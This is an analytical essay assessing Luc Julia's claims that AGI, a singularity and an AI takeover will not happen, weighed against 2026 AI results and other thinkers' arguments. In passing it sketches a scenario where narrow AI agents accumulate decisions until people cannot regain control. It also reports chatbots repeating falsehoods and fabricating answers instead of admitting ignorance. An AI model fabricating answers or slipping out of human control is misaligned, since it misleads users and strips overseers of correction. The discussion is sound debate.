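# Luc Julia's case against AGI, the singularity and the Terminator image of AI

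## Luc Julia and the three things he says will not happen

Luc Julia is a French-American engineer, born in Toulouse in 1966, who made his name working on getting computers to understand speech. He co-invented Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and is now chief scientific officer of the carmaker Renault. Since 2019 he has argued in books, talks and interviews that artificial intelligence, as most people understand the term, does not exist. He also makes three predictions: that nobody will build a machine with general intelligence, that there will be no "singularity" in which machines improve themselves beyond human foresight, and that machines will not take power from people.

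### From SRI to Renault

Julia studied mathematics and computer science in Paris and took a doctorate at the engineering school Télécom Paris. According to Télécom Paris' *Luc Julia, world-renowned expert in artificial intelligence, joins Groupe Renault*, he began his career in 1994 at SRI International, a research institute in California, where he created a laboratory called the Computer Human Interaction Center. He studied all the ways a person might address a machine, including gesture. In Welcome to the Jungle's *The One Who Co-created Siri* (2020), he explained that speech came first because it was easier to put a microphone in a computer than a camera. Recognizing the words was a separate problem from understanding their meaning, which he still called "really tricky" in 2020.

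Siri goes back to 1997, when the public web was growing, Google did not yet exist, and Julia and his colleagues thought people might find things online by asking aloud. In its profile *Luc Julia*, Thinkers50, an organisation that ranks management thinkers, credits him and the engineer Adam Cheyer with writing Siri's core patents at SRI.

Around 2000 he left research for start-ups and helped found BravoBrava!, Soliloquy Learning and Orb Networks. He told Maddyness, a French start-up news site, that he is proudest of Orb Networks, which let people play any of their media on any phone. In 2010 he went to Hewlett-Packard, where he took charge of 250 engineers and built ePrint, a line of printers connected to the internet.

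Julia worked at Hewlett-Packard before Apple, although his own account in 2020 gives them in the opposite order. Thinkers50 lists his posts newest first, with Apple above HP, and the dates support this order. He joined HP in 2010, Siri reached the public in 2011, and he was at Samsung by 2012. ActuIA, a French news site about AI, says he stayed at Apple for about a year.

He stayed much longer at Samsung. According to Ingeniøren's *Luc Julia*, he ran innovation there from 2012 to 2017, with a strategy based on connected household devices, and then helped set up the company's AI laboratory in Paris, which opened in June 2018. He joined Renault in April 2021. A Thinkers50 profile that lists his 2026 book still gives Renault as his employer.

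### What he did for Siri

Cheyer created Siri as a company in 2007, ten years after the first work at SRI. Julia, who was busy with companies of his own, told Welcome to the Jungle, "I wasn't part of it". Apple bought Siri in 2010, and Cheyer then asked Julia to come back to what Julia calls "our baby".

At Apple, Julia was in charge of everything to do with Siri, and he describes the infrastructure behind it as the hard part. The start-up had about 150,000 users, few enough to serve from a machine at home, but Apple expected 300 million. Apple's existing iTunes data centres mostly stored files, whereas a speech assistant has to compute an answer quickly every time somebody talks to it, so his team built the servers and data centres from scratch. Apple's version offered about five services, down from about 17 at the start-up, because each service required an outside partner and Apple preferred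 to do things itself.

Julia can accurately be called co-inventor of the technology at SRI and later director of Siri at Apple. This substantial record gives him real authority on how much engineering sits behind a machine that seems to converse, but rather less on what later systems of a very different design will be able to do. His forecasts about those systems should be judged on the arguments he gives for them.

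### The books and the title

Julia first made the case in *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* ("Artificial intelligence does not exist"), which he worked on with the novelist Ondine Khayat (Julia and Khayat, 2019). An English version followed in 2020. A French sequel in 2025 took up generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code on request. The public had seen none of these systems when the first book came out. The sequel's English version, *The AI Illusion: Why Machines Aren't Creative* (Julia, 2026), contrasts what they can do with what their promoters claim, and argues that generative AI recombines existing data and creates nothing.

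Julia had spent two decades building AI by the time he published his 2019 book, and he means its title seriously, though its claim is narrower than it sounds. He argues that no machine has intelligence that works like ours, not that AI can do little. When the book appeared, ActuIA reported that he was separating "Hollywood's" artificial intelligence from the real kind, which he would rather call "augmented intelligence", meaning tools that extend what people can do. He expects a great deal more of these tools. In 2020 he predicted assistants in medicine, transport and every other domain, and he thought machine learning would help decode DNA and put that knowledge to use.

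Julia blames the fantasies about AI on its name, which he says the public took literally. The publisher's summary of Julia and Khayat's book quotes a passage that traces the confusion to "un immense malentendu" (an immense misunderstanding) at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field. There the mathematician John McCarthy got his colleagues to adopt the term "artificial intelligence" for a discipline that, in Julia's view, had nothing to do with intelligence.

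This is a plausible account of how the public came to be confused, but it is too simple as history. McCarthy and three co-organisers had already used the phrase in 1955, in their funding proposal for the meeting, where they explained it with a conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They may have been wrong, and they were certainly wrong about how long it would take, but the name described an ambition they really held, and nobody misunderstood them. Their wording also allows for a possibility that Julia's title rules out, because a machine that simulates intelligence has to produce the right results but need not get them the way a brain does.

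### The Senate hearing and the dispute over his record

By 2025 Julia was explaining AI to French legislators. Sénat's *Convocation* (2025), the official notice to members of the Senate's economic affairs committee, scheduled his hearing for the morning of 18 June. He was the only witness on the agenda, and the Senate arranged to stream the session live and keep the video online. The notice introduced him as an AI specialist, scientific director of Renault and the designer ("concepteur") of Siri, and it credited nobody else with Siri.

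A video that summer attacked his CV and the accuracy of his technical statements. The newspaper Libération examined the criticisms and found them partly exaggerated.

Julia's own 2020 account of his CV is more modest than the introductions other people write for him. The venture capital firm Daphni introduced him on its podcast, in *Luc Julia*, as "a co-founder of Siri alongside Adam Cheyer", which his own account contradicts. Speak Out UK, the speakers' bureau that takes his bookings, calls him "one of the masterminds" in its own *Luc Julia*, a description vague enough to be defensible. It also prints a warm recommendation from Cheyer, signed as co-founder of Siri. Whoever inflated the label, Julia had given the accurate version in print five years before the dispute.

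The charge about technical accuracy is more serious for his case. Knowing whether he built Siri's data centres, or whether his publicity exaggerates his career, would not show whether he is right about language models. Each of his claims has to be identified and then tested separately.

### Three terms and three denials

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a single AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks people can do. Specialised AI, by contrast, does one kind of task, such as playing chess or recognising speech. Definitions of AGI vary, and the differences matter more than usual here. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI by results, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition doesn't depend on how the systems work. A stricter one requires human-like intelligence, meaning that the machine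 works the way a mind does.

Julia moves between a claim about AI's capability and a claim about its likeness to human intelligence. In the 2020 interview, he first said there would be no "generic, general AI", only many assistants for many domains. A few sentences later, he ruled out something "close to our own intelligence". These claims differ because a system could be generally capable without resembling human intelligence.

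Whether one of Julia's older predictions has failed depends on what counts as a self-driving car. The headline of Colombain (2019), *Nouveau monde. Luc Julia*, a piece for the broadcaster franceinfo, pairs his denial about AI with the claim that the self-driving car "n'existera jamais" (will never exist). Waymo, a sister company of Google, now runs a commercial driverless taxi service in several American cities. The prediction has failed if a self-driving car is one that carries passengers with nobody at the wheel. It has not yet failed if the car must be able to go anywhere a human driver can, because Waymo's cars run only inside defined service areas.

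His denial of AGI is also conditional. He said in 2020 that general intelligence "won't be achieved through math", and he doubted that quantum computing would change this. He allowed that biology might achieve it, but only after "a very long time", since nobody yet understands the brain. The publisher's description of Julia's *The AI Illusion* similarly calls AGI "scientifically impossible with current approaches". So he is ruling out one approach to AGI, the one every large AI company now takes. He supports this claim by comparing AI to a toolbox in which each tool does its own job.

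The technological singularity is a predicted point at which self-improving machine intelligence changes the world faster than people can foresee or follow. Each generation of AI would build a better one in less time. Julia rejects the idea and singles out the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Elon Musk for spreading it and the fears around it.

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Julia's third denial covers only part of this risk. The summary of his 2019 book is addressed to readers who fear that wicked robots will seize power and control the world, and he says this takeover will not happen. Even if he is right, people could still cause an existential catastrophe with AI, for example by using it to design a pathogen.

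Julia's three denials are separate claims. Ruling out AGI does not rule out a singularity, and ruling out a singularity does not rule out an AI takeover, as three imagined futures show.

In the first scenario, somebody builds an AGI that can do the work of a lawyer and a chemist. Making a better one still takes years of experiments and new chip factories, and its owners can switch it off whenever they like. Julia would be wrong about AGI in this case, but right about the singularity and the Terminator.

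In the second future, no system becomes general, but one becomes extraordinarily good at one job, improving AI. AI then progresses faster than anyone forecast, but people stay in control of it. This is the least plausible of the three futures, because a machine that good at AI research could presumably design a general one. It is still coherent if general AI is unachievable for some separate reason, as Julia maintains, or if AGI means a machine that thinks like a person.

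In the third future, a takeover happens without AGI or a singularity. Companies and armies hand more and more decisions to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. Each agent is narrow, and progress is steady enough to predict. Eventually, people find that they can no longer take back control of those decisions.

In each future, exactly one of the three things Julia denies comes true while his other two denials hold, so none of his denials follows from either or both of the others.

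Evidence for one denial can still support the others. The best-known routes to a singularity or a takeover involve AGI, so a good argument that AGI is impossible would make both less likely. How much less likely depends on what the argument means by AGI. It would make a large difference to show that machines will never match people across most intellectual work, but very little to show only that they do not think the way people do, because a system can improve its successors or escape human control without thinking like a person.

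## His argument that artificial general intelligence cannot be built

Julia makes his case against AGI in interviews and talks, a few sentences at a time. Put together, it runs like this:

1. Today's AI is mathematics applied to data.
2. Each AI is a tool for one particular problem, like a hammer in a toolbox.
3. Human intelligence is a different kind of thing, and nobody understands the brain well enough to build one.
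4. So the present methods will not produce AGI.

Julia's conclusion that artificial general intelligence cannot be built depends on the premise that only human-like intelligence can be general. Without that premise, a machine could lack human intelligence and still do what people do. Julia tends not to address the premise, but most of the disagreement over his case is about whether it is true.

### How much he rules out

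Julia's claim has varied in strength over the years. In the 2020 interview with Welcome to the Jungle, he left only biology as a possible route, because it is the closest thing to a brain, though he said that in computing with living matter "we are nowhere". He set quantum computers aside because they only mean "applying math in another dimension". In 2023 he appealed to a human "je ne sais quoi". By 2026 he was claiming less, namely that present methods will not yield machines that reason, learn and create across domains, whatever the data or processing power. This is El Khoury's (2026) account of Julia's latest book in *5 Takeaways from The AI Illusion*, a review written for language teachers.

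By making an exception for biology, Julia concedes that general intelligence is physical and could in principle be built, so he needs to explain what living cells can do that computation cannot. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google whom MIT's Poggio Lab interviewed about his book *What is Intelligence?*, argues that intelligence is "substrate-independent", meaning that it doesn't depend on what the system is made of. Nobody has proved this, but Julia gave no specific reason in 2020 to reject it. A "je ne sais quoi" doesn't identify anything that anyone could look for in a brain or test for in a machine.

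The 2026 version is the one worth testing because it is a prediction about existing systems, but "present methods" is vague. The best models now write and run programs during a task, which ChatGPT could not do when it launched in 2022. If Julia treated every such addition as a new method, no result could count against his claim.

### Mathematics applied to data

Julia presents the history of AI as a single line of calculating machines. According to a listener's notes on his December 2025 talk, *Mythes et réalités des Intelligences Artificielles génératives* (2025), he starts with Pascal's mechanical calculator of 1642. Logic-based "expert systems" follow from the 1960s to the 1990s, and statistics takes over once the internet supplies enough data. In his account, the later stages differ mainly in how much data they use: 100,000 to a million pieces for machine learning, 10 to 100 million for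 deep learning, and a billion to a trillion for generative AI.

He is right about what a language model is made of. It is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the model predicts its data well, and running it is arithmetic. But we can't infer much about what a system can do at a given scale from what it is made of. Brains work by chemistry, for example, and they can still do algebra.

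Julia argues that generative AI is limited because it only recombines what people have already made. According to El Khoury's summary of the book, he also argues that it models language without understanding it, because it doesn't grasp how words refer to the world. Even if both claims are true, recombination is a limit only if there is some useful intellectual work it cannot do, and the way to find out is to look at what the systems produce.

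### One model family, several unrelated jobs

Julia says in UTC Interactions' *Targeting intelligent AI regulation* that "each AI is specific and designed for a particular problem", and that each one is better than we are at its own task. This is a good description of the AI he worked on for most of his career. IBM's chess computer, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. If the toolbox comparison holds for AI in general, no single system should do well at several unrelated jobs.

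OpenAI's GPT-6 family is a good test case. In November 2026 the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect all the points of a network. Researchers had wanted such a method for decades. Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra. They checked, simplified and clarified the proof themselves.

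OpenAI released *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* the same month. The models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code, work previously done by specialised biology software. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), describes how GPT-6.2 approached one target, a receptor on immune cells. The model first proposed how the receptor and the new protein might interact, then wrote and ran programs to explore shapes and amino acids that would support the interaction. Across five targets, 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory (10.9%) showed signs of binding. In a second experiment, GPT-6.2 rewrote the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 128 of 182 redesigned versions still bound.

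GPT-6.2 Astra can also control a body to some extent. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts.

Astra's results on the test ARC-AGI-3 count against the idea that OpenAI simply trained one model on many jobs, as a defender of the toolbox comparison might argue. The test puts the player into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. When ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. In November Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The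 gap between those scores shows that the surrounding software still matters a good deal, but a collection of separate skills would not explain 70% on puzzles that the model had to work out as it went along.

Judged by general capability, Julia's 2020 forecast of many assistants and no "generic, general AI" has held up badly for work done on a screen. It has held up better for physical work, where a system that fails 39 of 100 attempts in a simulation is still far from competent. Vincent Ginis, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, likewise holds that AGI has arrived for "screen-based, knowledge-intensive tasks" but not yet for embodied ones. Today's systems still fall short of the strictest definitions of AGI, which require a machine to match people at nearly everything.

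The same results tell us almost nothing about whether a model has human-like intelligence. A new proof shows that the model can find proofs, but not whether it found this one in anything like the way a mathematician would. This is why people can look at the same systems and disagree completely. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, disputes a commentary in *Nature* which declared that AGI is already here, on the grounds that we should hold machines to the standard we use for people, who are not perfect either. Salvaggio traces this argument to functionalism, roughly the view that having a mind is a matter of what a system does.

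For most of the questions people ask about AGI, such as whether it will take their jobs or speed up science, it doesn't matter whether a machine works like us if it does what we do. Julia's best answer would be that how a machine works is evidence of how it will fail. We trust people in new situations partly because we know roughly how they fail, and a system that gets its answers by another route may fail where no person would. That is a good reason to test such systems hard before relying on them, but it isn't a reason to think that they can't be general.

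The proteins and the network method are useful and new, so if recombining old material can produce them, recombination is not much of a limit.

### The 40% and the 99%

Julia also argues that general systems perform badly. The headline of Delano's *There's no point in developing these big 'things' like OpenAI* (2025) comes from him. According to the notes on his December 2025 talk, AIs that do everything make an enormous number of errors (40% for ChatGPT), while specialised ones built on data we trust can reach 99% "pertinence", or relevance.

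The notes date the 40% figure to "septembre 2005", which must be a slip for 2025, since ChatGPT was released in 2022. They don't name a study, but one by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, matches both the month and the number. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), published on 4 September, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. ChatGPT's rate was 40% (Euronews, 2025).

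If this is Julia's source, he has overstated what it shows. NewsGuard's analysts ask chatbots about claims they know to be false, using neutral, leading and malicious prompts, as Axios explains in *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). The result measures how easily a chatbot repeats a known falsehood when pushed, not how often ChatGPT gets an ordinary question wrong.

The same audit also undermines the lesson he draws. Claude and Gemini are as general as ChatGPT, but they repeated falsehoods in 10% and 17% of their answers, so generality alone can't explain ChatGPT's 40% rate.

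His explanation of why chatbots make things up is stronger. In the 2026 book, as El Khoury reports, he argues that training penalises a model for answering "I don't know", so it produces something plausible instead. NewsGuard's figures fit this. Between the two audits, the share of questions the chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero, while their false answers nearly doubled. NewsGuard's press release (2025) also gives a combined failure rate, which counts both refusals and false answers. This fell from 49% to 35%, because the drop in refusals outweighed the rise in false answers.

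More recent measurements are mixed, and all of them concern news. Eleven chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). The company Forum AI found factual errors in nearly 36% of answers about elections, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The test in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is the most useful because it compares chatbots with ordinary search engines, which people would otherwise use. In July, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots. The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and failed less often than the search engines.

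The 40% figure was fair for one hard test of one product, and "enormous" errors remain a fair worry about news. The notes contain no source for the 99% figure, and direct comparisons of the two kinds of system in medicine offer little support for it.

The best evidence for Julia comes from *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026). Practising American doctors, who did not know which system wrote each answer, rated the specialised tool OpenEvidence above three leading general models for accuracy and usefulness. But the questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and an earlier study that drew its questions from a company version of ChatGPT found the general models ahead.

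Elsewhere the general models mostly win. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test of 38 language models on medical cases, the general-purpose GPT-5.2 came well ahead of the best specialised medical model, but it scored only 39.2%, so neither kind was close to 99%. *HIVMedQA* (2025), on HIV care, found that medical models mostly failed to beat general ones. It suggests that a model trained on a narrow set of medical texts can lose the broad command of language it needs for an ambiguous case. Results on medical images are more even. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that specialist models often did better on the kinds of image they were made for but struggled with rare kinds.

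Results in protein design are similarly mixed. GPT-6.2's 10.9% is below the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised program, though the two figures come from separate experiments. On a computer test of fitting small molecules to proteins, GPT-6.2 was right about 93% of the time and the specialised DiffDock-L 50%, according to 金融界's *OpenAI称GPT-6无需专用生物模型可设计蛋白质结构，但筛选仍依赖专用模型* (2026). But specialised programs supplied the amino-acid sequences for the 322 designs and helped choose which to test, so Julia could fairly point out that the general model still needed them.

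A deeper problem with his contrast is that both of the ways he proposes to specialise an AI usually start from a large general model. One is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen material. The other is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks things up in a chosen set of documents before it answers. A hospital that follows his advice will probably end up using a restricted version of a general system, which somebody has to build first.

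### A proof that it is impossible?

Julia's missing premise, that only human-like intelligence can be general, does have serious defenders. The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further than he does. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, published in 2023, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, and that no machine will reach even the general abilities of a crow. Slightly simplified, their argument goes:

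1. An AGI needs an intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
2. The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system are a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

In the technical sense used here, a complex system's behaviour depends on its long history, not just its last step or two, and averaging over time loses information about it. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that a model trained on past data from such a system cannot predict what the system will do next. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. They argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, not just beyond today's technology, and compare it to a perpetual motion machine.

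William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's own university, answers them in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He objects that they claim a mathematical impossibility without a mathematical proof. He argues that they show only that no known kind of model can predict a complex system, which makes the task impossible in practice for now. To prove it logically impossible, they would have to rule out every kind of model anyone might invent. He adds that the textbook on complex systems they rely on describes such systems as "algorithmic" and not beyond understanding.

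Rapaport also objects to the second step. He distinguishes simulating a behaviour from emulating it. One system simulates another's behaviour if it computes the same function, by whatever procedure, and emulates it if it also uses the same procedure. A pocket calculator and a schoolchild both get 408 from 17 times 24, but they use different procedures. Rapaport thinks most AI researchers want only simulation. The simulation needn't be perfect either, because people vary and make mistakes, and an AGI has only to fall within the human range.

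The results of 2026 favour this second objection. Nobody modelled a mathematician's brain to get the network method, and OpenAI did not emulate a biochemist. Landgrebe and Smith also consider and reject routes to AGI that avoid emulation, but they treat mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for AGI and expect conversation machines to fail. That position is harder to defend now that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots. Rapaport's reply is also limited, since it shows only that nobody has proved AGI impossible.

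Julia's exception for biology is hard to reconcile with their proof. If someone could grow a general intelligence from living cells, software emulation would not be the only way to engineer one, and their second step would be false.

### The car that "will never exist"

Colombain's 2019 headline gives Julia's forecast about the autonomous car without defining "autonomous". Engineers generally use a scale from the standards body SAE International. At level 4, a car drives itself without anyone having to be ready to take over, but only in the places and conditions it was designed for. At level 5, it can drive itself anywhere a person could drive. Level 5 best fits Julia's wider argument, because a level 4 car is a specialised machine and so fits his toolbox view of AI.

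If he meant level 4 self-driving, he was wrong. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026). In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

If his claim is read as being about level 5 autonomy, he has been right so far, and events in November 2026 are a good example. On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says there were no injuries or collisions, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets.

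Few human drivers would try to get past a police roadblock by mistake. Rapaport foresaw mistakes like this when he discussed Landgrebe and Smith's demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof. He wrote that such cars might have fewer of the accidents humans have and some new kinds of their own, and that what matters is whether serious accidents fall overall. By that measure, Waymo's cars are doing well even though they make strange mistakes.

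Seven years without a level 5 car is weak evidence that there will never be one, and there may be no particular day when the forecast is proved wrong. If Waymo keeps adding cities and gets its cars back onto the freeways, its level 4 service could cover nearly every trip its passengers want to make without meeting the definition of level 5.

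## The singularity, and his charge that Kurzweil and Musk spread fear

If Julia were right that nobody can build AGI, the usual account of the singularity would lose its first step. But the reasoning behind it depends less on general intelligence than its best-known writers suggest.

### From Good's machine to Kurzweil's dates

Leroux and Larivée (2025) recount in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* that the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957, spoke of a point at which technology would change too fast for people to anticipate or understand. In 1965 another mathematician, I. J. Good, described how this could happen. An "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence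 explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, popularized the word "singularity" with a 1993 paper for a NASA conference. He saw four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: a single computer, a large network, people closely linked to computers, and people with biologically improved brains. He expected the technical means to exist within thirty years, by 2023, and wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

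Ray Kurzweil reasons mostly from a trend he calls the law of accelerating returns. According to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, a summary of a 2025 interview, he says that the computation a dollar buys has grown 75 quadrillion-fold since 1939, which is about 56 doublings, or one every year and a half. In Time's *10 Questions for Ray Kurzweil*, he explained that thirty doublings get you to a billion, whereas thirty ordinary steps get you only to 30. He forecast in 1999 that AGI would arrive by 2029, and he puts the singularity at around 2045. Leroux and Larivée report that he has moved his date for the singularity up to 2030, but in the 2025 interview he kept the later date.

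Kurzweil's singularity also differs from Good's, because Kurzweil expects people to merge with AI and become "a million times smarter" rather than be left behind by machines.

### When each machine arrives sooner than the last

Reduced to what it needs, Good's argument goes:

1. People build a machine that is better than they are at AI research.
2. That machine builds a better AI, which is also better at AI research.
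3. Each generation arrives sooner than the one before.
4. So AI soon improves faster than people can follow.

The third step doesn't follow from the second. Suppose each generation makes research *s* times faster, but the next improvement takes *d* times as much work. Each generation then takes *d*/*s* times as long as the last. Say the first takes a year, and each time research speed doubles and the work grows by half. The second generation takes nine months, the third takes under seven, and even an endless series would fit into four years, though in practice physical limits would end it sooner. If the work triples each time instead, the generations take 12, 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though each machine is a better researcher than the one that built it.

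Good defined his machine as superior to humans at everything, but his argument relies only on its skill at designing machines. Julia's denial of AGI therefore doesn't refute the argument if one of his specialised tools can do AI research.

Another of Julia's claims would block the argument at the second step, because a program with the limits he describes could hardly design its successor. In *There Is No Such Thing as Artificial Intelligence*, the English edition of his first book, Julia and Khayat (2019) write that AI systems "don't invent anything new" and that a robot with a specific task "cannot create another task on its own".

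The same book describes an example that fits this view poorly. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from 30 million moves and then improved by playing against a copy of itself. It won with strategies that Julia calls "not at all human". Kurzweil's favourite example is its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules and still surpassed human players.

This was self-improvement in one narrow domain, and it worked because a game of Go has a clear winner. Some AI research also has clear measures of success, such as whether a new design trains faster or makes fewer errors, but there is no such measure for decisions like which problem is worth a year's work.

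### How much of the research AI does

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. It also contributes ideas, as GPT-6.2 did with the network method. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 160 years, with the company's model Claude. According to Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?*, the proof excited Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta and thinks AI could soon automate much of scientific research, including AI research. Two days after the announcement, Elon Musk posted about entering the singularity.

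Musk's conclusion is premature. A great proof shows that AI can do very hard intellectual work, but a singularity requires AI to keep speeding up its own improvement. Even the share of AI research that AI does is a poor guide to this, because the remaining work limits the overall speed. If AI did 90% of the research instantly and people took as long as ever to do the other 10%, the research would go ten times faster, but it would get no faster after that, however good AI became at its own part.

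Experiments need chips, electricity and time, and a shortage of any of these could also hold back a runaway. Leroux and Larivée point out that Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years, must end when the parts can't get any smaller. They also show how hard it is to tell whether it already has. In 2022 the head of Nvidia said the law had ended, and a few days later the head of Intel said it still held, each while launching new chips. The end of Moore's law wouldn't by itself rule out a runaway, though, since companies can also buy more chips or find more efficient methods.

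Money could run out first. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, warns in *Yann Le Cun, le « parrain » de l'IA, fustige xAI* that "une énorme bulle" (an enormous bubble) may burst unless the big laboratories spend less and charge more. People could also decide to stop. The French AI safety centre CeSIA notes in *La dernière invention ?* that the two most advanced companies now say, in essence, that they may have to interrupt their work, though they are carrying on with it.

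Zoom Tech reports that LeCun also objects on technical grounds, saying that today's systems can't do physical tasks that a child learns naturally and that language models alone won't reach general intelligence. This matters less for the singularity than for AGI, because software research doesn't require physical skills, although building a chip factory does.

A runaway depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than research gets harder. Julia doesn't address this in his arguments against AGI. Kurzweil's curve doesn't show it either, because it tracks the price of computation and not how much that computation helps researchers.

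### Two charges in one

In the abstract of *There is No Such Thing as Artificial Intelligence*, his talk at the computer graphics conference SIGGRAPH, Julia says that unrealistic promises about AI allow "a few charlatans" to make us believe machines could one day take power. In his 2019 book, he says that alarmists who predict robot domination and enthusiasts who think AI will solve everything are both "talking nonsense", and he calls the idea of a robot takeover "a tactic to induce fear".

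Julia groups the accusation of overselling AI with the accusation of frightening people. This is understandable, because both the promises and the warnings assume that AI will become very powerful, and he thinks it won't. But someone can exaggerate what AI can do without scaring anybody, or warn about it without having anything to sell.

Neither passage names Kurzweil or Musk. Julia's most direct charge against Musk comes second-hand, in the headline of a video interview with Julia. The French citizen-journalism site AgoraVox published it on 11 November 2026 as *Dr Luc Julia : "Elon Musk ment depuis 2014"* (2026), or "Elon Musk has been lying since 2014". The headline doesn't specify what Musk is accused of lying about.

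### Kurzweil oversells but does not frighten

The charge of fearmongering is wrong about Kurzweil. In 2014, after Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned that AI could threaten humanity, Kurzweil answered them in a Time magazine article, *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that AI would not be the first existential threat, recalling how he had sat under his school desk during civil-defence drills in the 1950s. Technology, he argued, had brought both benefit and harm ever since fire, which kept people warm but also burned down their villages. In the 2025 interview he called the threats from AI "real and serious" but thought people could avoid them, as they had so far avoided nuclear catastrophe. Leroux and Larivée list him with Musk among those worried about AI, which is misleading, because he is an optimist.

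It is much easier to show that Kurzweil oversells than that he spreads fear. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes his plan to bring back his dead father, using 50 boxes of papers, DNA that tiny robots would collect from the grave, and memories they would extract from Kurzweil's own brain. His forecasts also vary. He told Time that people would multiply human intelligence a billionfold by the 2040s, a thousand times the increase he forecast in 2025. His claim that 86% of his 147 predictions for 2009 came true within a year rests on his own count.

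Kurzweil's forecast of AGI by 2029 has held up better than his critics expected. Experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 thought AGI was about a century away. Kurzweil sets a high bar for it, "what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time", and no system meets that bar yet. But after the results of 2026, his date looks much closer to the truth than the experts' 2100, and closer than Julia's "never" for present methods.

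### Musk does both

Musk has tried to alarm people. In 2018 he said that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI, according to Axios' *Elon Musk*. By 2020 he was predicting that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years and go on to become "an immortal dictator", according to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), which announced Landgrebe and Smith's book. In The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), an interview from July, he again gave a timeline of about five years, but for the more ambitious milestone of AI exceeding the sum of human intelligence. He expected humans to lose control within ten years.

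Musk also sells AI. Fortune (2025) reported that at the launch of his company's Grok 4 in July 2025, he called it the smartest AI in the world and said that AI would "most likely" be good for mankind. In December, eWeek's *Elon Musk’s ‘AI Nightmares’* (2025) described him as losing sleep over AI. These statements are compatible, because something that will most likely go well can still go catastrophically wrong.

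Musk's overselling is easiest to prove in his promises about cars. In 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that there would be over a million Tesla robotaxis the following year. Neither happened on time. Yet Julia is kind to Tesla in his 2019 book, and gentler with Musk about cars than about anything else. Julia notes that Tesla's Autopilot only assists a driver, but he is convinced that such cars will eventually save tens of thousands of lives, and he would rather trust his children to an autonomous car than let them drive.

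### Could hype end the research?

Julia thinks such talk does damage. In his SIGGRAPH abstract, he warns that we risk abandoning all research in the field while machine learning is still in its infancy. In his 2019 book, he calls this danger a third "AI winter", a period in which interest and funding fall sharply. He dates the first to the early 1970s and the second to the late 1980s.

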